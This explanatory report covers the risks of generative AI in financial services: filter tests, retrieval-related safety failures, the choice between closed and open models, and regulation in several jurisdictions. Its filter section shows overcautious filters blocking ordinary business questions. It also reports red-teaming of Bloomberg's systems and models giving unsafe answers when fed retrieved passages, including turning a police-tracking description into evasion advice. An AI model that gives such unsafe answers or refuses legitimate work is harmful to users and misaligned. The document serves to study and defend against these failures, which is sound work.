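Some answers are unacceptable for a financial firm even when they are accurate. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, drew up a list of such content risks at Bloomberg. Several of them had worked on BloombergGPT. The list has 14 categories. Some would appear on any list of this kind, such as offensive language, discrimination, defamation, personal data and attempts to trick the system into ignoring its instructions. Others come from financial law:

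- Impartiality covers advice on what to buy, sell or hold, price forecasts, ratings, and suggestions of a broker or trading partner.
- Misconduct covers non-public information, market manipulation, bribery, and telling one market participant what another is doing.
- Confidential disclosure covers other sensitive information, whether it belongs to a person or a business.

Two further categories leave room for the rules of a particular country or product.

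Impartiality matters most to a company that sells information, because a technology vendor that acts like an adviser may be regulated as one. Everything FinGPT-Forecaster produces would break an impartiality rule, because it is designed to forecast share prices. Some safety standards for general chatbots allow financial advice if it carries a disclaimer, but Gehrmann and colleagues doubt that this is enough for firms whose advice the law already regulates.

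They then tested whether four open filters, separate models that label a user's question or a system's answer as safe or unsafe, could catch such content. Testers with backgrounds in finance, security and AI spent four sessions trying to get unsafe answers from Bloomberg's question-answering systems, and annotators labelled 5,898 of the questions and 772 of the answers unsafe. The team also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should block. They ran each filter with its original instructions and again with Bloomberg's categories added.

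| Filter | Instructions | Unsafe questions caught | Unsafe answers caught | Ordinary questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Original | 7% | 1% | 0.0% |
| | Extended | 2% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| | Extended | 23% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | Original | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| | Extended | 22% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Original | 10% | 2% | 0.0% |
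| | Extended | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

Every filter missed most of the unsafe material. Describing the new categories in the prompt barely helped three of them, and ShieldGemma improved only by also blocking a third of ordinary questions, which would make a product unusable. Almost every set-up let through "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a well-known fund. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had fixed the developers' own categories too firmly for a new prompt to change them.

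The test is harder than everyday use because the questions came from people trying to cause trouble, and newer filters may do better. But the filters also did badly on topics their developers designed them for, such as violence and weapons. Their published scores on such topics were between 76 and 94, while three of them scored only 34 to 58 on Bloomberg's examples. A firm that buys a filter therefore has to test it on its own users' questions, as it would any other model.

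General filters can also block legitimate research, such as an analyst's question about whether a company has a history of child labour. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, such as limits on which data the system can reach, filters, disclaimers where they suit the product, and staff who review what the filters flag and can suspend a user's access. Limits on data are probably the strongest layer for a bank that holds confidential files on several takeovers at once, because a search program can't reveal the contents of files it has no access to.

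None of these layers is designed to catch ordinary mistakes. The list mainly covers harmful content and leaves general accuracy to other tests, so a polite summary with the wrong withdrawal terms would pass every filter.

### Retrieval can weaken a model's refusals

Bloomberg researchers found that a model trained to refuse harmful requests can become less safe when it answers from a trusted set of documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave clearly more unsafe answers with the passages. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

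Harmful passages explain little of this. The search returned only safe passages for about 95% of the questions, yet Llama 3 still answered 7.9% of those questions unsafely. In one case, a model turned a description of how police track cars with GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit. Models also added their own knowledge, although they were instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the models failed to refuse because a request to summarise sources does not resemble the situations in which they had learned to do so.

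A filter from the Llama Guard family classified the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both settings used the same method. The effect varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers stayed below 2% throughout, while GPT-4o's was about three times as high with safe passages as without any. All 11 models date from 2023 or 2024, and researchers were still building better tests of the problem in September 2026, such as *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026). These results mean that a model's published safety scores do not carry over to a product that adds search, so a firm buying such a product has to test the whole system.

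### Closed service or open model

Bloomberg kept BloombergGPT private both to protect its archive and because a model trained on press releases, news and filings could help someone write convincing fakes. A false takeover announcement can move a share price before anyone checks it. Wu and colleagues considered how other developers had released their models, such as under an open licence, by application, or as a paid service that withheld the parameters. They noted that even a release to selected researchers could lead to a leak.

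The argument about fakes has weakened since 2023, because anyone can now download a general-purpose model that writes convincing fake press releases. The argument about the archive still holds for any company that sells its data.

The strongest argument for a closed service is that the supplier can run checks that its customers cannot. Wu and colleagues describe written guidelines for annotators, reviews before launch by Bloomberg's central risk and compliance staff and by the heads of the relevant product, such as newsroom leaders, and monitoring afterwards. Ashcombe could not match that with one risk officer. A closed service would also give it licensed data and a company to complain to. But customers cannot see the results of those reviews, and Bloomberg still had to correct dozens of its AI news summaries in early 2025. Because ASKB chooses a model for each query, a customer's 300 checks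 may also cover a mixture of models that changes the following month.

The strongest argument for an open model such as FinGPT is that the firm controls it. The version stays the same until the firm changes it, so test results remain valid for longer, and client data can stay on the firm's own machines. Outsiders can also find faults. They discovered that the demo used accounts companies had not yet published only because the code is public, and nobody outside Bloomberg could find a similar fault in its closed product.

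Anyone can examine FinGPT's adapters and much of the data behind them, but Meta has not published the text on which it pretrained Llama 2. The MIT licence for FinGPT's code gives no rights to the articles that the code downloads from Reuters or Seeking Alpha, so the firm needs its own agreements to use them. The licence also provides no warranty, and the firm has to replace ageing adapters itself.

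| | Closed service such as ASKB | FinGPT on the firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Hidden | Public |
| Training text | Hidden | Partly public |
| Prompts and search code | Mostly hidden | Public |
| Version | Supplier can change it | Fixed until the firm changes it |
| Client data | Goes to the supplier | Can stay in-house |
| Rights to documents | Part of the subscription | Firm must obtain them |
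| Upkeep | Supplier | Firm |
| Losses from a fault | Contract decides | Firm bears them |

Ashcombe, with 40 advisers and no engineers, would do better to use the closed service and run its own tests. A bank that has a technical team and files it may not send outside has good reason to prefer an open model, though probably a recent general-purpose one rather than a FinGPT adapter.

### American rules for banks

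On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that American banks had followed since 2011, with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the main ideas of independent review, validation before use, comparison of a model's output with real outcomes, and monitoring. The agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

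The new guidance covers AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore probably covers a bank's use of a classifier such as FinBERT to label headlines, but it does not cover the use of FinGPT for the same task, because FinGPT generates text.

Generative AI is still supervised despite the exclusion. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, reads the guidance as leaving it subject to the usual expectations for managing a bank's risks. The OCC announced in April that the three agencies would formally ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. By June they were questioning banks privately but had not yet prescribed anything, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears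 Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were increasing their scrutiny, partly out of concern for financial stability.

The OCC's framework for examiners followed on 4 November and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The bulletin announcing it, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from a recent executive order's term for what federal law had called artificial intelligence. The framework's 16 components include permitted use, human oversight, outside suppliers, testing and recovery from failure. Banks need not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. Even so, banks that know what examiners may ask will probably prepare answers.

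State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### American rules for advisers and brokers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on its general rules for investment advisers. It proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology in 2023 but withdrew it in June 2025. An adviser owes clients duties of care and loyalty, and its recommendations must suit the client and have a reasonable basis. These duties apply whether or not the adviser used a model.

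Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, has encouraged advisers to use AI within limits. In January he said they could use it to help decide how to vote clients' shares, but that systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). In February he asked the industry how securities law should treat AI (Cadwalader, *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026*, 2026). In October, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reported that the division's director had told advisers not to wait for official guidance.

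SEC examiners are already asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026). Shaw (2026) found in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have clear policies on human oversight or on how suppliers should handle cybersecurity.

Firms that exaggerate their use of AI also risk a penalty. In March 2024 the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their AI. The SEC's marketing rule forbids advisers to make untrue or unsubstantiated statements. Nicodemus (2026) suggested in *By creating a new AI and exams position* that a new SEC post for AI and examinations could lead to stricter enforcement of the rule.

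Advisers also risk disclosing too little about AI. They must give clients a brochure that describes their business, and *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV more often than they admit* (Green, 2026) reports on a study of 388 of these brochures. About 92 disclosed that the firm used AI, and about 107 mentioned AI as a risk. The difference doesn't prove that any firm hid its use of AI, because a firm can face risks from AI that others use. The researchers also warn that the totals depend on the counting method.

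Brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as well as the SEC. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 of June 2024, FINRA reminded them that its rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. A broker must therefore supervise staff who use a model, and its messages to clients must be fair and balanced whether a person or a model wrote them. A broker must act in a private client's best interest when it makes a recommendation, but the standard for institutional clients is looser.

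### The European Union, Britain and Singapore

Approaches outside the United States are increasingly diverging, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

In the European Union, the main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires a firm to recommend only products that suit the client's knowledge, finances, aims and tolerance for risk. The firm must also explain to private clients in writing why its advice suits them. Under Article 54 of the regulation that implements MiFID II (2017/565), using an electronic system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for judging suitability. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority reminded firms that these duties apply to their use of AI, including outside tools that staff use without their managers' knowledge.

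The EU's AI Act adds little for an adviser, because investment advice is not on its list of high-risk uses. Systems that judge whether an individual is creditworthy are on the list, unless they only detect fraud. A lender that builds such a system on an open model and uses it under its own name counts as the provider, so it takes on the heavier duties of a developer, such as technical documentation and risk management. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. A lender can find the date that applies to it in the current text of the Act.

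Britain has no general AI law. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers personally accountable for their areas. The Bank of England's model risk principles, which have applied to larger banks since May 2024, define a model more broadly than the American guidance does. The definition includes models with qualitative output, so a bank cannot assume that a model that writes text summaries is exempt.

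The Monetary Authority of Singapore published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. In November 2025 it proposed more detailed guidelines for all financial institutions on managing AI risk, including risk from generative AI and agents. Firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls from development to retirement. They would have a year to comply once the guidelines were final.

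### Who answers for a wrong summary

In an invented example, one of Ashcombe's clients has $200,000 and needs all of it within a year to buy a house. The adviser considers a private credit fund, which lends to companies and promises a good income. The model's summary includes the sentence "Investors can withdraw every quarter." That is true, but the summary omits that the fund pays out at most 5% of its value each quarter. The adviser recommends the fund. Nine months later, investors ask to withdraw 20% of the fund's value in one quarter, so each receives 25% of the amount requested. The client gets $50,000 and cannot buy the house.

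Ashcombe answers to the client first. The adviser, not the software, has the duty to have a reasonable basis for advice, and the prospectus was available. The firm's tests included only ten questions about withdrawal terms, which would reflect badly on it if it had told advisers they could rely on the summaries. If it had told them to read that part of the prospectus and the adviser had not done so, more of the blame would fall on the adviser, but the firm would still have to show that it supervised its staff.

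The client's route to compensation varies:

- In the United States, the SEC can penalise the firm, but federal law gives an adviser's clients almost no right to sue for damages. The client would rely on the contract and on state law, often in private arbitration. A broker's client could take the claim to FINRA's arbitration service.
- In the EU, Ashcombe could not blame the electronic system, because of Article 54. The client would claim under national law.
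- In Britain, a private client can sue over a breach of the suitability rules or complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. The regulator can also pursue the senior manager responsible.
- In Singapore, an adviser must have a reasonable basis for a recommendation, and a client who reasonably relied on bad advice can claim damages.

The supplier's liability is less clear. The supplier has a contract with Ashcombe but not with the client, and software contracts usually limit the damages a supplier must pay. Ashcombe would have a better claim if the supplier had promised to announce model changes and then replaced the model without notice. Ashcombe could check the log to see which version wrote the summary.

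American regulators might also ask whether the supplier was itself giving investment advice. The law exempts publishers whose advice is the same for every reader. A summary of a prospectus would probably be exempt, but a recommendation to buy a particular fund based on one client's holdings looks much more like personal advice. Products that connect to users' portfolios are moving towards such recommendations.

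Product liability law would not help the client much. The EU's revised directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not investment losses. In 2025 the Commission also dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

The amount of checking that makes it reasonable to rely on a summary is also unsettled. No regulator has set a number of tests or an acceptable error rate for prospectus summaries, so a court or arbitrator would probably compare Ashcombe's checks with those of similar firms. That standard could be low if few firms have clear policies, but Ashcombe could not count on this, because the sentence missing from the summary was in a document the adviser had a duty to understand.

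If Ashcombe had built the system on FinGPT, its duties to the client would be the same, but it would have no supplier to share the loss. The volunteers who wrote the code gave no warranty and never agreed to Ashcombe's use of it. Ashcombe chose, adapted and approved the model, so it would bear the whole loss unless its insurance covered the claim.
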